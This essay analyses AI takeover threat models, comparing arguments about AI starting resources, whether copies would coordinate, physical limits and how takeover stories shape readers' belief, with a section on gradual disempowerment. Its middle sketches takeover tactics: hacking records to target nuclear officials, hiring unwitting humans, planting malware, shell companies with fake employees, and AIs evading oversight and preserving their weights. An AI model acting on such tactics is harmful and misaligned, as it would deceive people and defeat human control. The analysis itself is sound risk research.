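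Like wealth, greater capability might hurt an AI in practice, because people may watch it more closely. A more capable AI may also need more computing power. If a superintelligence needed 10^17 operations a second, Karnofsky's 10^30 operations would run only about 300,000 copies for a year. He expects developers to run fewer large models or more small ones only if the total output is at least as great. A superintelligence could make the same choice and use weaker AIs as workers, if it could make them obey.

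The table shows which cases each argument covers, for a reader who accepts its starting claim.

| | Almost no starting resources | One or two datacentres | Enough computing for hundreds of millions of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Neither | Neither | Numbers (starting case) |
| AI somewhat above human level | Neither | Neither | Numbers |
| Superintelligence | Minimal-asset (starting case) | Minimal-asset | Both |

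The bottom right corner, a superintelligence with vast numbers of copies, has two lower bounds, and the higher one applies. Someone who gives a superintelligence a 50% chance of winning from nothing, and human-level AIs in vast numbers a 70% chance (both figures are invented), has to give a superintelligence with vast numbers of copies at least a 70% chance. Some forecasts fall in this corner. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of "millions of instances" working at 10 to 100 times human speed, in a passage quoted in *Counting AGIs*.

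Neither argument covers the four cases in the upper left, although several well-known scenarios belong there. One is Sable's, since Sable is not yet superintelligent for most of the plot. Another is Karnofsky's own scenario, in which a single escaped AI starts with human-level ability and almost nothing else, in a world with few other AIs. Someone could believe both arguments and still doubt these scenarios, so the case for each one depends on its details.

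The table also leaves out any AI below human level, and real systems don't fit neatly into one row because they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. An AI that was superhuman at breaking into computers but very bad at running a factory might succeed or fail at a takeover depending on which skill it required.

### Using only the premises one needs

Ricón says that a case of this kind should use only the premises its conclusion requires. A reader can reject any extra premise. If a case for AI risk depends on both a hostile AI and self-replicating molecular machines, a chemist who doubts the machines has a reason to dismiss the whole case, even if a hostile AI would be dangerous without them.

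Ricón's own case assumes that molecular machines, continued self-improvement and superhuman persuasion are all impossible, which goes further than just leaving the molecular machines out. These are extra premises, but each makes things harder for the AI. If it could still win, it should also be able to win in a world where some of the three were possible. Ricón says in Nintil that more advanced AIs would be a problem "a fortiori".

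To illustrate the minimum that would be dangerous, he imagines that everyone at Google can communicate by telepathy, remember as much as they like, and think 100 times faster than normal. He believes this group could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time. Google has over 100,000 employees, so they would do at least 10 million years of thinking every year. They think too fast to count as a human-level AI in Karnofsky's sense. They belong in the middle of the table, where neither of the other arguments applies.

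Ricón then sketches some ways such an AI might act once it had copied itself across one or two datacentres:

- It breaks into a department store's records and recognises a customer who belongs to the American nuclear chain of command. An ordinary hacker might never notice the name. The AI now knows where this person shops and when, and can arrange for somebody to steal their phone.
- It posts tasks online and pays strangers to carry them out, perhaps in a cryptocurrency.
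- It plants malicious software in equipment that a defence contractor is building.
- It uses a stolen identity to register a company and open a bank account, neither of which requires anyone to appear in person. It hires a chief of staff, who believes that the founder is a reclusive engineer living on an inheritance. The company builds robots. To hide how much work the AI does, it invents employees who chat with the real ones on the company's internal messaging system. Eventually the robots can run the factory themselves.

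The last of these, Ricón's, is the most developed. He expects that somebody would eventually notice a factory run entirely by robots with human-level skills. Without nanotechnology, he concludes, an AI needs either people's cooperation or a fair number of general-purpose robots, and he isn't sure that it could design good robots without trial and error and experts on site. Because the AI would need people at first, he doubts that it would release a plague early on. It might threaten to release one, but then governments would learn that the AI existed.

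Karnofsky follows Ricón's rule only in part. He drops superintelligence, but he assumes that there are a huge number of copies, that they have a place in the economy, and that they are willing to act together. Ricón thinks the large number of copies is unnecessary, because one fast system with a perfect memory and good plans would be dangerous enough. But his argument assumes speed and planning ability, which Karnofsky's does not. Since each argument makes assumptions the other doesn't, the rule can't settle which is stronger. That depends on which assumptions are more likely to be true.

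### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky asks readers to assume that the AIs coordinate against humanity, and mentions only in passing that they might do this by opening email accounts and writing to each other. Critics reply that this would likely get them caught. A company's security staff could read the messages, or pose as an AI and ask another about the plan. An AI invited to revolt would have to consider whether the invitation was a test. It would also need to believe that enough others would join, because a failed revolt might get it deleted.

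Better methods of building trust would help the AIs, but many of them would help people too. If AIs could check each other's intentions by examining their internal workings, companies could probably use the same methods to check the AIs, which may make a plot easier to detect.

Copies of a single model have an advantage in coordinating, because each can predict the others by working out what it would do in their place. But identical copies don't necessarily share an aim, just as two equally selfish twins can think alike and still quarrel over an inheritance. If each copy's aim is a high score on its own task, their aims differ, and most copies may gain nothing from a revolt.

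AIs from different companies would find it harder to coordinate, and no single company has most of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. If that remained true, copies of one developer's AI could not outnumber all other AIs, and people could use the loyal AIs against the ones that rebelled.

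Karnofsky replies that such a balance of power wouldn't help if AIs everywhere were willing to coordinate against people. This is true, but it assumes the willingness that the critics doubt. Still, the critics have to rely on disagreements among AIs that would each like to be rid of human control. This is uncomfortable, because human groups that dislike each other have often allied against a common enemy.

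### Machines that people run

People could shut down an entire population of AIs by turning off the servers it runs on. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he isn't much reassured, because he expects a large population to find some way to protect itself, such as the headquarters. Much then depends on whether people discover the headquarters before the AIs finish it.

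Even with a secure headquarters, hundreds of millions of AIs could not repair a power line without people or robots. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that a developer can copy software almost instantly, while workers have to build each robot from physical parts in factories. So an AI population could grow a thousandfold in a month and still depend on human labor for years.

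The same limit applies to weapons. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production, and thinking was only part of the work. The number of researchers in the world has risen enormously since the 1950s, but the pace of discovery has not obviously risen as much. A hundred million extra scientists would make less difference than one might expect if they had to share the same laboratories.

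This objection is strongest against an AI population that tries to win within its first year. Karnofsky's AIs can wait, because he expects people to keep giving them more of the economy, perhaps including robots and military aircraft. They could also try to take control of existing weapons instead of inventing new ones. But if they wait, the danger comes more from what people hand over during those years than from the 300 million copies at the start.

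### How fast companies could put the copies to work

Probably no company could make use of 300 million new workers at once. A manager given even a thousand new office workers would have to decide what each should do, who should check the results and how to stop them from getting in each other's way. AIs could do much of the managing, but customers, regulators and suppliers would still move at their usual speed. A new medicine would have to go through trials however quickly the AIs invented it.

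A slow rollout would give people time to notice trouble. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He points out that civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs, yet people can still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. The comparison is reasonable, but governments have also put down many revolts after an early warning. With AIs, they could also retrain or replace a model after the first serious incident, an option they don't have with human rebels.

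Rivalry between countries could take that time away. If the United States and China each believed that the first to build human-level AI would gain a lasting military advantage, neither would want to spend a year investigating a few suspicious incidents. Their governments might also move the most important AI work to guarded sites with independent power supplies, built to survive a missile attack. Such a site would keep out spies and saboteurs, but it would also closely resemble the headquarters that Karnofsky's AIs would otherwise have to build in secret.

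## What the stories do to readers' belief in the risk

Readers can reject a sound argument and accept a poor one, so how these stories affect belief in the risk is a separate question from whether an AI could take over from nothing. Some people who try to explain AI risk expect a concrete path from a computer to a catastrophe to make the danger easier to believe. Others expect a strange path to make the whole case look absurd, including the parts that don't depend on it.

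### A materials scientist's complaint

In the 2013 LessWrong post *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI", an older name for AI whose aims suit people), a user called leplen, who was finishing a doctorate in computational materials science, asked why writers on AI risk kept bringing up molecular nanotechnology. leplen already believed that an AI smarter than humans could take control of the Earth by ordinary means, such as rigging elections, making friends and killing enemies. But talk of AIs that crack protein folding set off "every crackpot alarm I have". If leplen had read about the step from smart computers to nanobots before reading other work from the same community, it would have been a reason to dismiss the subject as soft science fiction.

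leplen suspected that nanotechnology was a *burdensome detail*, an added particular that makes a story less probable, though it may make it feel more vivid. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10%, with 3% for takeovers that use nanotechnology and 7% for those that don't (all invented figures). Someone who presents the nanotechnology story as the danger is then defending a 3% claim instead of a 10% one. A reader who decides that nanotechnology is impossible should still keep at least the 7%. leplen feared that physicists, and other people who get uncomfortable when an explanation seems to invoke magic, would throw out the whole 10%.

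One commenter replied that nanotechnology usually serves as a lower bound on what an AI could do. On this reading, the claim is only that nanotechnology or some similarly powerful technology is possible, which is much easier to support. The logic is right, because adding an alternative can never make a claim less probable. But a plot has to follow one route. A reader of the 2008 story reads about vials, a beaker and a speaker, and may well judge the danger by how plausible those details seem.

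Another commenter defended nanotechnology as a teaching device. Some people think a computer will never kill all humans because it will always need them, and nanotechnology offers these people "an obvious intuitive path to the apocalypse". Somebody objected that the same defence would work for a story about the Devil. The commenter replied that better arguments take longer to explain, and that a critic can't refute nanotechnology anyway, only point out that nobody has guaranteed it is possible. This may be true of an audience with no views about chemistry, but leplen was worried about people who know enough to ask how the machines would work. A storyteller who can't answer them loses credibility, even if they can't prove the machines impossible.

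Yudkowsky replied that *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book, contained plenty of physics. leplen answered that the matter might be settled for Yudkowsky but wasn't for his audience. Yudkowsky then complained that leplen had first called the idea unsupported and, when shown support, had switched to calling it bad publicity without admitting the change. Yudkowsky's complaint had some justification, since the original post makes both criticisms. But the publicity problem remains even if Drexler is right, because a reader who gives up at the beaker won't go on to read a technical book.

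leplen also argued a fortiori. If nanotechnology is controversial on LessWrong, whose readers are very sympathetic to futuristic ideas, it must be even less popular elsewhere. This is less secure than it sounds, because LessWrong also has an unusual number of readers who can argue about chemistry. One commenter there had tried to make a career of nanotechnology, and thought that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build it went well beyond Drexler's. Someone who has never thought about the energy it takes to move an atom might not object at all.

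Others have made similar guesses about audiences. An entrant in a competition for short AI safety arguments submitted the 2008 story almost word for word, but warned that technology executives, machine-learning researchers and perhaps policymakers would find it bizarre. The entrant recommended it only for special opportunities, such as talking to someone who already had some experience of futurism. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter recalled several posts in which AI sceptics gave Yudkowsky's "crazy leaps of faith about nanotech" as a key reason for rejecting the risk altogether.

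These reports show that the story puts some people off, but they can't show how many. Somebody who rejects AI risk because of nanobots probably has more reason to write a post about it than somebody who heard the same story and became slightly more worried.

### Causes that make an outcome seem more likely

An outcome together with a particular cause can't be more probable than the outcome alone, because the outcome might also happen another way. People often judge the combination more probable anyway, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports many experiments on it, and a few resemble the situation of someone reading a takeover story.

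In April 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of several events in the following year. Half the students judged only an outcome, and the other half judged a short scenario leading to that outcome. That July they ran a similar test on 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. The percentages below are geometric means, a kind of average suited to very small numbers.

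| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged it | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| A complete suspension of US–Soviet diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| A 30% drop in US oil consumption | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

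The forecasters' results are more worrying because many of them used scenarios in their work. Adding the invasion more than tripled their estimate. Each person saw only one version, so nobody had to compare the two. Readers of a takeover story are usually in the same position, since few of them start by writing down how likely they think a takeover is.

As with Daniel's two figures, the inconsistency in each row doesn't show which number is wrong. The students who judged the flood alone may not have thought of earthquakes. If so, the 2.2% was too low. A takeover story can also help readers by showing them a possibility they had overlooked. Someone who had never considered that an AI might pay a stranger to do laboratory work may reasonably think a takeover more likely after reading about it. The reader is mistaken only if they think the detailed plot is more probable than a takeover by any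 means.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that a detail has more effect when it seems connected to the outcome. They asked 115 students which was more probable: that a randomly chosen man has had a heart attack, or that he has had one and is over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. Another group was asked a version in which the man over 55 was a different, unrelated man, and only 29% made the corresponding mistake. So the colour of Galvanic's carpets would probably do little to make the story of Sable convincing. The pandemic, which leaves the world short of workers and so dependent on AI, should do much more.

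Another of their experiments described Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, who was under police investigation. In one group of students, 23% ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee as more likely than that he was a drug addict. Another group read that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% ranked this above drug addiction, even though it excluded killing the employee for any other reason.

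Tversky and Kahneman concluded from this and similar problems that a motive or cause tends to have this effect if it reasonably explains the event, seems fairly likely on its own, and doesn't immediately come to mind. An AI that hires an unwitting helper probably meets all three conditions for most readers. Molecular machines would explain how everyone dies, and few people would think of them unprompted, but whether they seem fairly likely depends on the reader. leplen found them less likely than superhuman AI itself. The same detail could make the story more convincing to a reader who knows little chemistry and less convincing to a materials scientist.

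Authors sometimes warn readers about this. Yudkowsky and Soares present the details of Sable's story as illustration, and leplen noticed that some people who tell nanotechnology stories begin by admitting that any detailed example is less plausible. Tversky and Kahneman's results on such warnings are mixed. In one experiment, people bet on which of several colour sequences would come up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of those playing for real money, 65% chose a longer sequence that contained one of the shorter options, although the shorter one had to be at least as probable. When the researchers showed a new group a written argument for each choice, 76% picked the correct argument.

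A similar explanation worked much less well for Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem, in which people judge that Linda, an outspoken former student activist, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They attribute the success with the die to betting, which makes people think about exactly when they would win. A takeover story is more like Linda's description than a bet, so a short disclaimer before it may have little effect.

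### Examples that make an outcome seem less likely

A person who has just imagined an event often thinks it more likely to happen. In an experiment on the 1976 US presidential election, people who imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning were more inclined to predict that candidate's victory. But the effect depends on how easy the event is to imagine. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 study) found that trying to imagine an illness can make it seem less likely if its symptoms are hard to picture.

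Most people can picture somebody opening a parcel and mixing the contents, but it is much harder to picture a protein that takes instructions from a loudspeaker and builds a better version of itself. If difficulty in imagining something has the same effect with technology as with disease, readers might stop believing the 2008 story at the step that makes its AI so powerful.

Psychologists have also studied "unpacking", which means naming some of the ways an event could happen when asking people how likely it is. Many studies found that this makes the event seem more likely. But *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that typical examples made no difference to people's estimates and atypical ones lowered them. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, students gave a higher probability to "death from a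 natural cause" than to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", even though the two descriptions cover the same deaths. The students seem to have thought mainly about asthma and flu, which kill relatively few people, instead of heart disease and cancer, which would otherwise have come to mind.

This is a problem for the reply that nanotechnology is only one example. The phrase "or some other natural cause" included every other natural death, yet the students still gave a lower figure. A reader who hears that an AI might win with molecular machines, or in some other way, may likewise think mostly about the molecular machines. Stealing money and bribing officials are more typical of how people have gained power, so these examples should be less likely to have this effect.

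Steven Sloman later found, with Philip Fernbach and Adam Darlow, that weak evidence for a prediction can make people think it less likely than they would with no evidence. They called this the weak evidence effect (Brown University, 2011). In one question, reproduced in *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, they asked how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. People who first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than people who hadn't read about the bill, although others who saw only the statement about the bill rated it as a point in favour.

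The effect also appeared when researchers offered people a bet. According to The Phoenix's *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''*, people could choose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2010. Those who learned that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate in Colorado were less likely to bet on the party. ABC News (2011) reports five experiments in all, including one on whether more troops would bring stability to Afghanistan.

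One explanation is that people concentrate on the cause they have just been shown and neglect the others. A $250 credit clearly won't transform the car market, and someone thinking about the credit isn't thinking about petrol prices or better batteries. Similarly, a reader may have a vague but reasonable worry about AI, based on how fast it is improving and how little anyone understands it. After reading about the beaker, they may consider only whether the beaker would work.

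*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) explains the effect by how people reason about a speaker's motives. Listeners assume that a speaker who is trying to persuade them will use the best evidence available, so if the evidence is weak, they conclude that there is probably nothing better. This is why a job reference that praises only an applicant's punctuality and politeness hurts the applicant.

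Tellers of minimal-asset stories deliberately argue from the hardest case. A listener who expects advocates to lead with their strongest case will assume the story is the best argument the teller has. If it seems far-fetched, the listener may worry less about all AIs, including those with money and datacentres. Tellers could reduce the misunderstanding by explaining at the start that they chose a hard case on purpose, though many people will hear the story second-hand without the explanation.

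None of these psychologists tested stories about AI. They asked about floods, illnesses, elections and cars, which people know something about, and the questions took a few seconds to read. A book-length story gives readers much more time to get used to a strange idea, and more chances to find something they don't believe. The experiments make both effects plausible, but they can't show which would be larger for a given reader of Yudkowsky's story.

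### How readers received Sable

Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* provide some evidence about a longer story, though most reviewers judge the whole book and not just the part about Sable. Two of the more useful ones are by self-described partial outsiders to the community around LessWrong.

The first, a reader called dvd with a background in academic social science and national security, wrote *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*. Before reading the book, dvd thought of extinction by AI as something like asteroid strikes, for a small number of experts to study, and suspected that AI executives talked about it to make their products sound impressive. The book moved dvd towards worrying, but dvd wrote that it "definitely did not convince me". dvd credits the change to Yudkowsky and Soares's apparent sincerity, since they were proposing something that would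 hurt AI companies' profits, and to their persuasive argument that nobody knows how close developers are to superintelligence.

The story of Sable mostly gave dvd new objections. The first part of the book had persuaded dvd that nobody can predict what an AI will want, but the story then gives Sable a strong desire to survive and to preserve its weights. Sable's copies also cooperate as if they were one creature. dvd pointed out that identical twins don't automatically cooperate, and that few people would agree to die and have a clone replace them. The general argument had not raised these questions so sharply. A story's author has to decide what each copy of the AI does, and readers can disagree with the decision.

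When another user asked for probabilities, dvd was reluctant to give one for extinction but accepted at least a 10% chance of something very bad, such as half of humanity dying or suffering severely. dvd would also press a button to pause AI development if doing so had no side effects. So a reader can reject the book's conclusion that everyone will die and still be fairly worried after reading it.

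The second reviewer, a Spaniard of about forty, wrote *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*. The reviewer found the book clear, liked its parables, and came to take the danger more seriously, with an estimate of "1/5 or so". But the reviewer finished it "not persuaded" and asked whether its plausible narrative was also true. The argument seemed to need too many unlucky circumstances at once: nobody can test a superintelligence safely, undo a mistake, or see what the AI is thinking, and the catastrophe comes suddenly. The number of conditions made the reviewer suspicious, whereas people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments tended to overlook that extra conditions make a story less likely.

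Neither reviewer says the story itself increased their worry. Both already knew something about LessWrong and chose to read and write about a book on AI risk, so they don't represent the general public. But their reviews show that a reader can find the story unconvincing and still become more worried because of the rest of the book. That is some evidence against the strongest version of leplen's fear, although neither reviewer encountered the story first.

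Readers inside the field disagreed about what the story assumes. Clara Collier takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but dislikes the book. In *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier (2025) grants that some elements of the scenario sound plausible but makes fun of its diamond-strength molecular machines. She also thinks that a very rapid rise from subhuman to superhuman ability plays a major role in the plot and that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend the idea.

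*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares limited Sable's self-improvement so that their argument wouldn't depend on an intelligence explosion. The reply is right about self-improvement, but Sable still becomes dangerous in one night, after Galvanic has trained it with a new method whose results nobody could foresee. A reader who expects AI to improve gradually has reason to object to that. Collier knows the subject well and still didn't see the limit as a concession, so other readers may miss it too, and an author gains nothing from making the AI's task harder if readers don't notice.

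Another reviewer, who recommends the book, thought the new method looked like a device to make the plot come out as the authors wanted. The reviewer also thought that each plot turn, such as the stolen cryptocurrency, the secret copy abroad and the lonely users in love with a chatbot, gave readers another chance to say that it sounded crazy. Some of these turns answer the old objection that nobody would connect an AI to the internet. Readers who no longer hold that objection are only given more to believe by the AI's escapes.

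The reviewer for the news site Transformer also wanted the warning to succeed. Transformer's *Book Review* praises the book for explaining why nobody can predict how a superintelligence would attack. But the reviewer found the writing smug, thought its "fantasy-novel flourishes" didn't project competence, and would have preferred more of the growing evidence from real AI systems. dvd also asked for facts and true stories, and thought the book was at its best when it described the strange behaviour of actual models. However, a commenter under the Transformer review found the book quite readable.

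### A version closer to today's AI

The makers of the video retelling had forty minutes for both the plot of Sable's story and the book's main arguments, so they simplified some parts, such as the pandemic, which comes in several waves in the book. AI in Context says many of the changes were also meant to make Sable more like a scaled-up version of current language models.

Their Sable thinks in tokens, as chatbots do, and runs as many separate copies instead of a single mind. It also retrains itself directly instead of relying on Galvanic's next round of training. The makers wanted to show that a dangerous situation might not require a major breakthrough in how AIs work, though they don't consider the book's version unrealistic.

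This is close to Ricón's advice to leave out premises the conclusion doesn't need. It should also help with readers who think a plot sounds like science fiction, because they may have used the remaining features themselves. But a simpler story isn't necessarily more probable. If Sable thinks in ordinary words, which Galvanic's monitors could read, something else has to explain why nobody discovers its plans and stops it. Viewers may not notice that this is now harder to explain, so they could find the video easier to believe than the book even though it is no better supported.

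### Persuading people and being right

A commenter in the 2013 thread thought leplen had confused winning support for AI safety work with finding out what an AI could do. Whether nanotechnology puts people off matters only for winning support. To find out what an AI could do, the important question is where, if anywhere, Drexler's reasoning goes wrong.

The commenter also saw a danger in choosing examples for their appeal. Advocates might stop mentioning nanotechnology because scientists laugh at it, and recruit many supporters with a story about hacking and bribery. If nanotechnology later turns out to be a real danger, those supporters may oppose the precautions it requires, such as strict checks on laboratories that make DNA to order. Leaving out nanotechnology does no harm if the same precautions would work against either danger. Conversely, advocates who keep a frightening but impossible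 example could lead governments to spend years guarding against it.

Readers can partly protect themselves by noting how likely they think a takeover is before they read a story, then asking afterwards what they learned. They might learn that some laboratories will make proteins from an emailed order, which they can check and which may justify a higher estimate. The excitement of Sable's escape and the silliness of the beaker only show how skilled the author is. If readers' estimates have changed a lot and they can't name anything new that would explain the change, they should probably reverse most of it.

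To test the effect of the stories themselves, researchers would need to measure more than belief in "AI risk". They could give one group the general argument alone, a second group the argument with a story about an AI that starts with almost nothing, and a third group the argument with a duller story about AIs that already run much of the economy. They could then ask everyone how likely each of three AIs would be to succeed if it tried to take over: a superintelligence with almost nothing, a superintelligence with large resources, and a human-level AI with large resources.

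If the story of an AI that starts with almost nothing raised only the first estimate, readers would have accepted its premise without applying it to AIs that start with more. If it lowered the second, they would have taken a weak example to be the best one available. If it raised the third, they would have applied the conclusion to AIs that the argument doesn't cover.

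## Whether the stories draw attention away from AI already in use

A story about AI can change what readers worry about as well as how much they worry. Critics make two complaints about this, which need separate evidence. The first is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does through biased decisions, faked images, false information and lost jobs. This would apply to any story in which AI ends civilisation, however much the AI owns at the start. The second is that minimal-asset stories in particular lead readers to picture the danger as an AI breaking out of a box with nothing, so they may overlook the AI systems that people have already supplied with computing power, access and customers. Several critics who make this second complaint fear a catastrophe themselves.

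### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature published a piece headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editors' view, the piece ended by calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. An existential risk is a danger of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. A week later the Washington Post quoted critics who thought that people worried about such risks were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it would not rule out a catastrophe.

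Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

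Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

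If the complaint is right, people who have just read about the end of humanity should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed those ratings. The third study reused measures from the first two.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
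| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Their impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only one of the six numbers, −0.42, shows the drop that the complaint predicts. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few effects will look real by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it didn't appear again in the third study, which was larger. The only change in the table that clearly passed the threshold was the increase of 0.18.

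In both studies that used the five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. But participants in the third study still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which a person who hears about extinction stops caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about larger effects. Participants read a few headlines, which is much less exposure than a book or a year of news coverage. They could also rate every risk highly, whereas a regulator with forty inspectors has to choose which risks to work on.

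*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, makes the same distinction. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. The Zurich experiments are evidence against the idea that the stories distract individuals, but they don't show whether the stories divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

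Another version of the complaint is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, and the resulting hype and investment draw attention away from current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. It offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the interest and investment, which then led to more worry about existential risk. More investment also needn't reduce concern about current harms, since companies worry about harms that damage their brands. The paper concedes that technology executives who resist regulation, and offer to regulate themselves instead, could distract from those harms.

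Experts, at least, don't seem to have focused on a single risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts could each pick the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%, disinformation at 22.1% and dangerous capabilities in AI systems at 21.6%. The five-year limit probably favours nearer harms, so the results are a poor guide to what the same people fear for 2050, but they give little sign that experts have forgotten present harms.

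### Losing control to AI that people installed

The complaint about minimal-asset stories is more about which risks they draw attention to than how much they make people worry. One researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, but added that a risk isn't the greatest one just because it is easy to talk about. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

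*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest account of what such stories might hide. They argue that people could permanently lose control of the world even if no AI escapes, plots or suddenly becomes much cleverer. They start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The other part is that these systems can't run without people, since companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second part is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen what happens when these systems don't need people.

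In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want, which gives farmers a reason to grow coffee and shops a reason to sell it. If AI did nearly all the work, most of the money would no longer reach people as wages, and producers would have less reason to care what people wanted. A company that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Students would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make it harder to keep people in them.

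The same could happen to governments. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives on something like oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens, and such states tend to listen to their citizens less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also listen to its citizens less. Rulers have to consider that human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but this government's police and soldiers might be machines.

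Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. People would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed them for anything. In the milder outcome they describe, people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford to live. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

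Gradual disempowerment lies outside the a fortiori argument, which is about an AI that tries to take over, because it doesn't require any AI to try. Becoming certain that an AI could or couldn't win from nothing would teach a reader almost nothing about it. This is the best support for the complaint about minimal-asset stories. Someone who treats whether an AI could escape and defeat us as the whole question may decide that it couldn't, feel relieved, and never ask what happens if people give it a role in their institutions.

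Some of the stories give more attention to AI in use than others do. In the Sable story, Galvanic's customers install Sable on their own networks, and the pandemic leaves the world dependent on AI labour. A reader could take a lesson about dependence from that plot, but the escape is more memorable.

Gradual disempowerment is also only a forecast, and some of its premises are doubtful. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, notes that gradual accounts generally assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled at systems that still needed human supervisors, the supervisors could go on strike. The comparison with oil states gives the forecast some support, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Labour's share of income has been steady for a century, which gives no sign that the process has begun, although AI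 could do little for most of that time.

People might also keep their power by owning the AI companies, but ownership doesn't guarantee influence when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the important assets before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is less frightening than it sounds, because the aristocrats lost their position to other people and mostly continued to live well.

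Some researchers consider this route very likely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI after inventing it, in a way that leads to extinction. He presents the number as a personal belief, and readers who are wary of confident figures for the nanotechnology story should be equally wary of this one.

### A collapse without a culprit

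*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, divides the possibilities differently. *Decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. *Accumulative* risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse.

In the decisive case, one superintelligence reaches into nearly every system people depend on, and each gain makes the next easier. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each do limited damage in one area, which makes the other areas more fragile. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much.

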